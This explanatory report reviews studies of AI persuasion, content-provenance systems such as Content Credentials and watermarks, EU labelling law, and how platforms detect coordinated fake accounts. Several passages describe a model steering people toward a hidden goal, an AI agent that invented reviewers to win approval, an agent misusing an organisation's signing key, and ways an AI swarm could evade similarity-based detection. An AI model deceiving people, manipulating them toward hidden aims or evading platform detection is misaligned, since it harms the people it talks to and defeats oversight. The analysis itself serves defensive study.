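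Participants barely noticed when a persuader's claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

An earlier study suggests why persuasive AI tends to be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Instructing the models to rely on facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, a larger gain than from any other rhetorical strategy they tried. But under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

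The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. As a defence, fact-checking every claim would reduce the number of false beliefs, but a model that kept to true, carefully selected claims might persuade people just as well.

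An attacker would not need one of the largest models. In the same project, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, a small open model, which anyone can download, wrote at least a dozen candidate replies, and the researchers sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer's refusal to let its own model write propaganda would not stop someone who used this method.

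### How much was left months later

All the effects so far were measured minutes after the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their experiments, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their views again. This was five to ten months after the conversation, and closer to ten for most. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

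So about 85% of AI's effect had disappeared. In the 2025 project, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The two projects used different models and issues, but together their results suggest that much of the effect fades in the first few weeks and that it keeps fading afterwards.

Still, a 14-minute conversation with a stranger had a detectable effect most of a year later, so participants had probably not just told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, though, and it measured the effect of only a few isolated conversations. Nobody knows whether regular conversations with the same AI would keep renewing the effect or people would get used to it.

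### Signing petitions and giving money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by just under 7 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

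When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they donated. People had already made their first donations, though, and a fading effect matters less when the persuader needs only one action.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested a more public kind of action. They gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. People who had talked to a persuasive AI for about seven minutes were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

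The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but of eight strategies it was the worst at producing signatures (16.2 percentage points). The strategy that produced the most signatures let the model combine all the others (23.7 percentage points), but it did only slightly better than helping people plan when and how they would act.

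Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, and those eight produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A campaign that wants protests or petitions may therefore not need to change anyone's mind. The implications for gatekeepers are less clear, because they may have no prior view about whether to approve a request.

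### What personal data adds

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern messages tailored to each person. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring messages. They gave the model a participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with facts such as age, gender and party, and used the same kinds of data to choose the most promising reply. Tailoring increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 percentage point.

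Akbulut and colleagues contrast this result with work by Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that AI messages written to suit a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They suggest that the two groups may have meant different things by personalisation. The format could also explain the difference. In a conversation, a model learns what someone cares about from their replies and can answer their objections, so data gathered about them beforehand may add less than it would to a single message.

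The small figure suggests that a campaign with a file on every voter would gain little over one that simply talked to them. It is weaker evidence about gatekeepers, because the experiments used demographic facts and political opinions, not knowledge of someone's debts, friendships or workload. The experiments also didn't test the choice of whom to approach, where the most useful thing to know is who can approve the request. AISI's agent had looked up a project's maintainers to find this out.

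### A model with a hidden goal

The Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people comes closest of the four to testing a misaligned persuader. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a goal that participants didn't know about. In the finance part, people thought they were trying out an AI investment platform, but the model had instructions to steer them towards one of two funds. The other parts concerned public policy and fictitious health supplements.

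One group talked to a model that had the hidden goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive. Another talked to a model that was also told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A third group had no conversation and read cards with arguments slanted in the same direction. Comparing the first two groups with the third therefore shows what the model added to one-sided reading. The model's effect compared with no persuasion was probably larger.

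The table gives the share of people who switched sides among those who initially preferred the other option, calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Field | Slanted cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was most effective in finance, where its advice also affected what people did with money. About 60% of those who talked to the version given only a hidden goal staked a bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, people who talked to either version were more likely to agree to sign a petition, but not clearly more likely to donate.

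On health topics, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and neither version of the model had a detectable effect on actions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants did find it repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

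The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American groups differed from each other in only five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act in the health and policy parts, but fewer of them became firmer in a view they already held. These comparisons combined people who had read cards with people who had talked to the model. They show that the three groups responded differently to the whole exercise, but they are weaker evidence that the AI itself was more persuasive in one country than in another.

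### Why manipulative cues did not predict success

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed the minds of nearly the same share of people. Akbulut and colleagues found a clear advantage for the manipulative version only in health, and in finance among people who already leaned toward the model's position.

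One reason may be that some cues put people off. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in a change of belief, while those in which the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media were more likely to. But the cause could run the other way, because a model might turn to fear or guilt after a person resists. The researchers also used an AI model to identify the cues, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. These errors could make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

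A filter that tried to catch persuasive AI by counting appeals to fear in its writing would easily tell the two versions apart, but it would let through the one with fewer cues, which was nearly as effective on policy. Such a filter might still be worth having, since manipulation can be wrong even when it fails, but it would be a poor measure of how many people had changed their minds.

Giving a model a hidden goal also seems to be enough to make it manipulate sometimes. Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations in which another AI played the participant. When the model's only task was to help the participant decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. The figure rose to 22.3% when the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and to 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. These percentages were higher than in conversations with real people, so they are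 a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

The experiment differs importantly from real misalignment because the researchers supplied the goal and the model followed its instructions. But the situation was much the same for participants, since someone who asks an assistant for investment advice can't see whether its bias toward one fund came from a researcher, a paying advertiser or a fault in its training.

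### The sceptics' case on reach

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that people were too worried about AI making misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personal. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

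Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that AI changed people's minds in the 2025 experiments but doubts that the results would carry over to an election. The researchers had paid participants to talk to the AI. Outside a study, a persuasive message has to compete for attention, and people find reasons to dismiss sources they distrust. He is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and news media will erode trust in them.

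Brendan Nyhan and colleagues take a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI becomes widespread, and they think it will still be hard to change public opinion on a large scale and make the change last. The drop from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points supports their view that changes in opinion are hard to sustain.

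The objection about payment is the strongest, and Hackenburg and colleagues raise it themselves in all three of their papers. A 14-minute political argument is a lot to ask of someone who isn't being paid. They also note that reach can matter more than persuasiveness, because the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is.

The claim that people will dismiss what they distrust has less support. Nearly half of the initial opponents changed sides after talking to an AI. They did not know it was an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite a separate study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make the messages less persuasive. People who distrust AI might still refuse to start a conversation with one, and experiments with volunteers cannot measure this.

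Evidence from 2024 is becoming a less useful guide. Models were weaker then, and much of the worry was about fake images and articles rather than conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some political campaigners and covert operators now use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

The argument about scarce attention applies to persuaders who have to find an audience, as the Iranian operators did. A misaligned assistant could influence the users it already has, although it would have to wait for them to bring up politics or raise the subject without arousing suspicion.

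Another reply is that a campaign can affect politics without winning arguments. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the paper on AI swarms, says in *AI swarms could fake public consensus* (City St George's) that the risk is moving from persuasion to manipulating what people think others believe. Thousands of accounts expressing the same opinion could make it look normal to someone who only scrolls past. The four sets of experiments involved one-to-one conversations, so they are not evidence for or against this.

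### What the numbers mean for a public

The million conversations whose cost was estimated earlier would reach 2% of an electorate of 50 million. If each one moved a person by 12.9 pp, average opinion in the electorate would initially shift by about 0.26 pp. Ten months later, at 1.9 pp per person, the shift would be 0.04 pp. Even these figures assume that people who were not paid to take part would be as easy to persuade as those who were. They also measure agreement rather than votes. However, a campaign that held its conversations in the last days before a close vote would lose little of the effect to fading.

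An assistant that had the same conversation with half the electorate would shift average opinion by about 6.5 percentage points at first, and almost 1 point of that shift would remain ten months later. It would be no more persuasive than the first campaign, but it would reach 25 times as many people. The sceptics' argument is therefore more reassuring about foreign operators, who have to build an audience, than about a system that millions of people already consult. However, an assistant that pushed one view in 25 million conversations would leave a great deal of evidence with its developer and users.

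### What they leave unknown about gatekeepers

None of the experiments tested gatekeepers, such as code reviewers or officials. The participants were members of the public who had little to lose by changing their minds. Gatekeepers usually have rules to follow and colleagues to consult, and may lose their jobs over a bad decision. They can also check what they are told, whereas Akbulut and colleagues had to stop participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody would discover that the charities in the policy part of the study were invented.

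The closest thing to evidence on expertise comes from the comparison of AI with human persuaders, in which AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This suggests that ordinary knowledge of a subject reduces AI's advantage over humans only slightly, but it doesn't show how much such knowledge reduces AI's total effect. It is unknown whether professional training, such as an auditor's, would reduce the advantage more than a voter's knowledge of the issue does.

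Some features of a gatekeeper's job could make persuasion easier. Gatekeepers read requests as part of their work, so an attacker doesn't have to compete for their attention as a political campaign does. And while changes in opinion fade, handing over a password or approving code can do damage before anyone has second thoughts.

The average effect of persuasion is also the wrong measure when an attacker needs only one approval. Suppose an AI system had a 5% chance of persuading each of 20 gatekeepers, any one of whom could grant its request. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice, the decisions would not be independent, because someone who refused a suspicious request could warn the others.

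## Content provenance: signed records, watermarks and labels

A voter who receives a video of a candidate, or a code reviewer who receives a message from a stranger, usually can't tell from the content alone who made it. Content provenance gives them other evidence of its origin to check.

### How a Content Credential works

Suppose an election office publishes a photograph of a notice listing polling station opening hours. The office's software can attach a Content Credential when it saves the file.

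The software first records assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as when the office made it, which edits followed and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters, from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can find another image with the same one. The software stores the hash with the assertions, so the record matches only this photograph.

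C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the resulting bundle a claim. The software signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should be able to use. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A company called a certificate authority vouches for the public key by issuing a certificate that links it to a named organisation or product. Secure websites use the same arrangement.

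When a voter opens the photograph in an app that supports the standard, the app checks whether the certificate belongs to a signer on its trust list, whether the signature is valid for the claim, and whether a new hash of the photograph matches the stored one. If someone has changed the hours in the picture since the office signed it, the hashes differ and the check fails.

If the check succeeds, the voter knows that someone with the office's key made these statements about this file, but not whether the statements are true. An employee who photographed last year's notice by mistake would produce an equally valid signature. C2PA says this in its explainer, and adds that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has a credential. Even a front organisation could use the standard honestly. Dark Clark's Social Research Center, which had real researchers and original reports,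 could have signed every report in its own name and passed every check.

The record can also be incomplete. If a newspaper crops the photograph in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop isn't recorded. When the newspaper next saves the picture in a program that does support it, the newspaper signs the cropped version and so implicitly vouches for the change. The reader then relies on the newspaper as well as the election office.

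### Gaps in the standard

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard behind Content Credentials. The team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, found faults in how the standard uses cryptography, though not in the cryptography itself. They advised against relying on Content Credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

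The most damaging fault is in how the standard handles stolen or misused keys. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate, but the standard makes checking for revocation optional to protect users' privacy. A researcher showed how to get a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

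The recorded date and location of a file can also be falsified. An outside service can add a timestamp to a signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so someone can replace it and the tools will display the new date without a warning. The standard also lets devices leave parts of a file out of the hash so that owners can later delete private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored the GPS location in one of these unprotected parts. The team changed the location of a photograph, and an approved tool displayed the false location. A real picture of a riot could seem to come from another day or city, which can mislead people as badly as a fabricated picture.

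Genuine files can fail the check too. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates partly explain such failures. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, which is longer than this image kept passing the check.

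Most of these faults can be fixed. Golaszewski and colleagues report that some of their suggestions were adopted in the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, though version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The coalition's programme for approving products relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Even if the standard had no faults, the Social Research Center's signatures would still be valid, because the standard is not designed to judge what a signer says.

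### Watermarks and fingerprints as backups

A signed record is also easy to lose. C2PA acknowledges that its design can't prevent someone from removing the whole record from a file. Records are often lost without bad intent. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and when a platform compresses an uploaded photograph, the image data changes and the hash no longer matches.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined how watermarks and fingerprints could fill this gap. They work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, but they are frank about the standard's limits.

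Because a watermark is part of the image or sound, it can survive when the attached record is lost. It can carry an identifying number used to find a copy of the credential in a database. With fingerprinting, a service calculates a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the image, stores it, and later looks for similar hashes. This adds nothing to the file. Small edits leave a soft hash unchanged, so it can help find altered copies. But two different images can have the same soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches.

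Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a check of all three methods could return. Only 20 justified high confidence. In these, either the credential is still attached and valid, or the watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file exactly. If the software finds a watermark but the hashes differ, the file has changed since it was signed. The researchers propose showing the public only the high-confidence results and leaving the others to forensic investigators. Many genuine pictures would then show no result, because ordinary compression is enough to prevent an exact match.

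Whether a watermark survives depends on what is done to the image. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that software could still detect a robust watermark called VINE-R in at least 93% of images after several kinds of AI editing, but in only 36% after a still image was turned into a video. None of these changes was an attempt to defeat the watermark. Young and colleagues expect governments and organised criminals to be able to defeat or remove all three kinds of signal, so the signals will mostly identify content from people who made little effort to hide its origin.

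Text is harder to mark than images. Plain text in a chat window can't carry a signed record, and text watermarks are less reliable when the passage is short or someone has reworded it.

### When a credential and a watermark disagree

Checking tools normally read the credential or the watermark, but not both, so they can miss a contradiction between the two. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated images, which they watermarked and signed twice each. One credential stated that AI had made the image. The other recorded only an edit in a photo program and omitted the AI origin, which the standard allows.

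Both credentials were cryptographically valid. When the researchers submitted an image with the misleading one to the public Content Credentials Verify website, the site presented it as human-edited. The site's only warning was that the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves, came from an unrecognised issuer. A certificate from a recognised authority would have removed that warning.

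Nemecek and colleagues then read both signals together and flagged any image whose watermark indicated AI while its credential did not. This sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The score was perfect partly because they used a single strong watermark, knew which one to look for, and did not test the method against anyone trying to remove it. If a forger removed the watermark, the method would not detect the false credential.

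The same weakness can discredit a genuine photograph. In what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real picture, perhaps to a patch of sky. The new credential accurately records that AI modified the image, but a website that shortens this to "AI-generated" would lead viewers to dismiss a real event. Young and colleagues suggest that websites show the changed area and a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

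### What platforms keep and show

Most people will never upload a picture to a checking tool, so a credential helps them only if the platform where they see the picture preserves the credential and displays it. In October 2025 the Washington Post took a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, that carried a Content Credential and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. A larger audit that year by Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found that several platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

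The makers of AI tools have not been thorough about watermarking either. A survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues found that only 38% of the image generators it examined had adequate watermarking.

When a platform doesn't label content, people may ask a chatbot whether it is AI-generated. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a test of three chatbots with Sora videos that no longer had their visible watermark. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora, but a chatbot that doesn't read the hidden signals in a file has to rely on how the video looks.

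Each of these audits covers one point in time, before the main legal duties to label took effect. According to Young and colleagues, a California law will require large platforms, from January 2027, to look for standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and show it to users.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists its main duties. Companies that provide AI systems must make sure that people know when they are interacting with one, unless it is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, and so must those that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* gives the maximum fine for a breach as €15 million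 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting the EU AI Act's marking and labelling duties. Six independent experts led the drafting. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers will generally need at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only one layer, and passages under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) need no watermark. Providers must also offer a way to detect their own marks, usually free of charge.

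A newsroom with a suspicious video would still have to try each company's detector. The code therefore requires providers that sign it to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared detection service.

Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. In August, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models. Two days after the deadline, Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reported that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had recognised the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. It is too soon to tell whether the law has increased the share of AI content that viewers can recognise.

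According to Loyens & Loeff, the law doesn't require disclosure of AI-generated text on public matters if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption is sensible for a newspaper that uses AI to draft a report, but it could also cover text from an influence operation. An editor who reviewed one of the Bogus Bylines articles and took responsibility for it would probably have met the conditions without knowing who had written it.

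### What to infer from a missing credential

As more cameras and programs sign their files, people may become suspicious of unsigned pictures. Whether that suspicion is justified depends on how many genuine pictures carry a credential when viewers see them.

If 100 of 1,000 images are fake, no fake has a credential, and 30% of the 900 genuine images have one, then 630 genuine images and all 100 fakes have no credential. An image without a credential therefore has a 100 in 730, or about 14%, chance of being fake. The chance was 10% before anyone checked, so a missing credential is almost no evidence that an image is fake. If 10% of images are fake, none of the fakes has a credential, and a share *s* of genuine images have one, the chance that an image without a credential is fake is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *s*)).

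| Genuine images with a credential | Genuine images without one | Chance that an unsigned image is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 10% |
| 30% | 630 | 14% |
| 95% | 45 | 69% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

At 95%, a missing credential is a serious warning, but nearly a third of the unsigned images would still be genuine. A disproportionate number of these would come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who had removed the record for fear of being traced.

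Viewers see a credential only if platforms preserve it. If photographers signed 95% of genuine images but platforms preserved only one credential in five, viewers would see credentials on 19% of genuine images. An image without a visible credential would then have a 12% chance of being fake, even lower than in the 30% case. Signing more images therefore does little for viewers as long as platforms discard most of the credentials.

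The assumption that no fakes are signed is also optimistic, given the Nikon case. If half the fakes carried a misleading credential and 95% of genuine images carried an honest one, the chance that an unsigned image was fake would drop from 69% to 53%. About 5.5% of the signed images would be fake, and their credentials would give viewers more reason to believe them.

Jia and colleagues warn against treating "no credential" as a single condition. The camera may never have issued a credential, a platform may have removed it, or it may have expired. They argue that a display should distinguish these cases where it can and otherwise show that the origin is unknown.

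AI detectors estimate from the content itself whether a machine made it. When fakes are rare, most of the content they flag can be genuine. Jia and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine images. Among 10,000 images with 100 fakes, it would flag 90 fakes and 99 genuine images.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. A liar can benefit from it without using AI, as long as the audience has heard of deepfakes.

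In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Their survey experiments included more than 15,000 Americans. False denials won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but generally didn't help when they had seen video of it. The surveys ran from 2020 to 2022, before anyone could generate realistic video from a sentence of text, so video may no longer be as effective against false denials.

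Tools for recognising fakes can make such denials more convincing. Young and colleagues cite an essay by Mahsa Alimardani about protests in Iran, where people used AI detector results to dismiss authentic material. After a reversal attack, a liar could point to an official-looking label. If 95% of genuine images had credentials, a politician could also cast doubt on a genuine unsigned image by truthfully observing that most unsigned images were fake.

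The best defence against a false denial is a signature the camera adds when it takes the picture, and Young and colleagues consider it the only reliable one. But it only helps people who own a suitable camera. If someone films police violence on an old phone, their footage becomes easier to dismiss as signed pictures become more common. So signed records can strengthen public evidence overall while weakening the evidence of people who can't produce them.

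### Do labels make AI less persuasive?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether a message persuades people less when they notice a label correctly saying that an AI wrote it. About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The researchers told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds.

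Labels do seem to affect how people respond to news. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the UK. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

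The two results are compatible. Readers of a headline have to judge whether something happened, and they have little evidence except the source. A policy argument supplies reasons, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote them. If this explanation is right, labels will work better against invented events than against the long strings of factual claims that made AI so persuasive in conversation. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and both studies used single texts rather than conversations.

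Freshfields reports that in user tests of the EU's new icons, those with a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand than those without one. People must notice and understand a label for it to have any effect, but Gallegos's participants noticed and believed their labels and were still persuaded.

### Against an AI system with its own aims

Without the private key, no attacker, whether a Russian operator or an AI agent, can produce a valid digital signature from a Peruvian education authority. Dark Clark's operators claimed to have impersonated such an authority. If it had signed all its messages, schools that knew to check could have recognised the forgery without knowing who was behind it.

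Official messages also avoid the difficulty with missing credentials, because a single office can sign everything it sends, which is impossible to arrange for every photographer in the world. The office's messages therefore belong in the last row of the table, where an unsigned message is certainly not genuine. This holds only if the office never forgets to sign, the signature survives delivery and the recipient can check it. The Arizona image that stopped validating after a year shows how hard these conditions are to meet.

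Signatures would have done less against AISI's agent, which invented reviewers instead of impersonating real ones. An invented person can have a valid key, since there is no real reviewer whose key it should match. The maintainer needed to know whether the accounts belonged to separate people, which requires a different kind of proof than a signature.

One advantage of watermarks against a misaligned AI is that the company running the model can add them automatically, without the model's cooperation. If a commercial assistant began to promote its own aims, its longer replies could still carry the usual watermark, which investigators could use to trace copied text back to the company. But Young and colleagues point out that malicious content from open models will carry no such marks. An agent with internet access could in principle have an open model write its messages, and rules for commercial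 providers would not cover that text.

The EU's exemption for short text could also cover persuasion by chat. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's normal replies averaged about 390 tokens, well above the threshold. But its shortened replies, which were as persuasive as the coached debaters', averaged only about 72 tokens and would need no watermark. A watermark might make little difference in a private conversation anyway, because the reader rarely has a detector and often already knows that the other party is an AI. The participants in Google DeepMind's finance study knew they were dealing with an AI but lacked information about its goal, which a watermark doesn't record.

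Provenance also offers no protection against true statements chosen to mislead. If a photographer had used a secure camera at the Peruvian school's Bandera event, every check would have confirmed that the picture was authentic, but the picture's history would not have shown the forged email behind the event.

An AI agent that already has access to a signing key may be the hardest case. Organisations are giving agents more of their routine work, which can include publishing. A valid signature shows that the organisation's key was used, but not whether a person approved the message. An agent may not need to steal a key to misuse it. Young and colleagues explain that on an ordinary computer, hardware can stop a program from copying a key but does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it, and that anyone with administrator rights can alter the signing software. They were thinking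 of human attackers, but an agent with those rights could do the same.

They consider signing in a well-run data centre much safer, because the administrators there have good reason to keep the service honest. That reasoning depends on the administrators being people. An organisation could require a named employee to approve every signature, whatever software prepares the message. An AI agent would then have to persuade one more person to get a message signed.

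## Platform integrity teams: finding fake and coordinated accounts

Platform integrity teams look for signs that accounts that agree with each other are run by the same person, since signatures can't show this. They can sometimes find such signs because it is hard to run many accounts and keep them all looking unconnected.

### From a suspicious account to a published report

An investigation can begin with an automated alert, a user's complaint or a tip from a government or another company. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) mention three signs that platforms can look for: accounts that post in the same rhythm, duplicated content, and shared metadata (technical details such as a common internet address).

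The team then works out which accounts belong together by looking for coincidences too unlikely to be chance. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, each with a 1% chance of sharing any particular article. If a suspicious account has shared one article, about a million others will have shared it too, so a match is almost no evidence of a connection. If it has shared five articles, the chance that an unrelated account shared the same five is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Across the whole platform, investigators would expect 0.01 such matches. If they found forty, the accounts would almost certainly have something in common.

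Accounts can behave alike for innocent reasons. Members of a trade union, for example, often share whatever the union sends them. Investigators therefore also look for links that genuine supporters would be unlikely to have, such as a single phone used to register accounts for supposed residents of four countries.

Attribution, or identifying who runs a network, is often the least certain part of an investigation. For example, Instagram's information placed one of the Iranian operation's invented journalists in Iran, but that doesn't establish who the operator works for. The platform can act without knowing who runs the accounts, because fake accounts break its rules regardless.

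A platform integrity team can delete fake accounts or shadow-ban them, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the operator. Removing one account warns the operator to change the others, so teams have a reason to remove a whole network at once. Removal can also provoke a government. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues recount that Facebook suspended government-linked accounts during Uganda's 2021 election, after which Ugandans lost access to Facebook.

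Finally, the platform may publish what it found. Other companies can then search their own services for the same operator, but the operator can also learn from the report which mistakes to avoid.

### Which clues depend on human operators

Some clues exist only because the people running the accounts get tired, work shifts and have limited budgets. Others come from things any attacker needs. The last column of this table is inference, because nobody has been able to examine a campaign that a misaligned AI ran for its own purposes.

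| Clue | Where it comes from | Would an AI system leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts only during one country's office hours | Staff work shifts | Only if people supervise it closely |
| The same text on many accounts | Writing new text takes staff time | Rarely, because rewording costs almost nothing |
| Mistakes typical of foreign speakers | Staff write in a second language | Rarely in major languages |
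| Shared phone numbers, devices or internet addresses | Every account needs a registration and a connection | Yes, unless it can obtain separate ones |
| Linked payments | Adverts, servers and phone numbers cost money | Yes, if it pays for anything |
| Heavy use of a language model | Every persona's messages take computing | Yes, but the company hosting the model sees it, not the platform |

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that AI-run personas are more likely to give themselves away through mistakes in many African languages than in English, because current models perform worse in those languages. But the tools for detecting such personas are also weaker in those languages, which makes language mistakes a less reliable clue.

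### How an AI swarm could defeat detection by similarity

In their *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues describe a malicious AI swarm as one that maintains lasting identities and memories, coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content, adapts in real time to people and platforms, needs little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

Their argument is that platforms have usually found coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be independent, and that a swarm can avoid being similar. Each account can have its own face, slang and posting rhythm. In the example of the shared articles, the number of chance matches depends heavily on how much two accounts have in common:

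| Articles that both accounts shared | Expected chance matches among 100 million accounts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

A swarm could give each account different articles that make the same point, so that no two accounts had more than one article in common. Each account would then be hidden among a million ordinary users. Older operations could have done this too, but they would have needed staff to find the articles and write a new comment on each.

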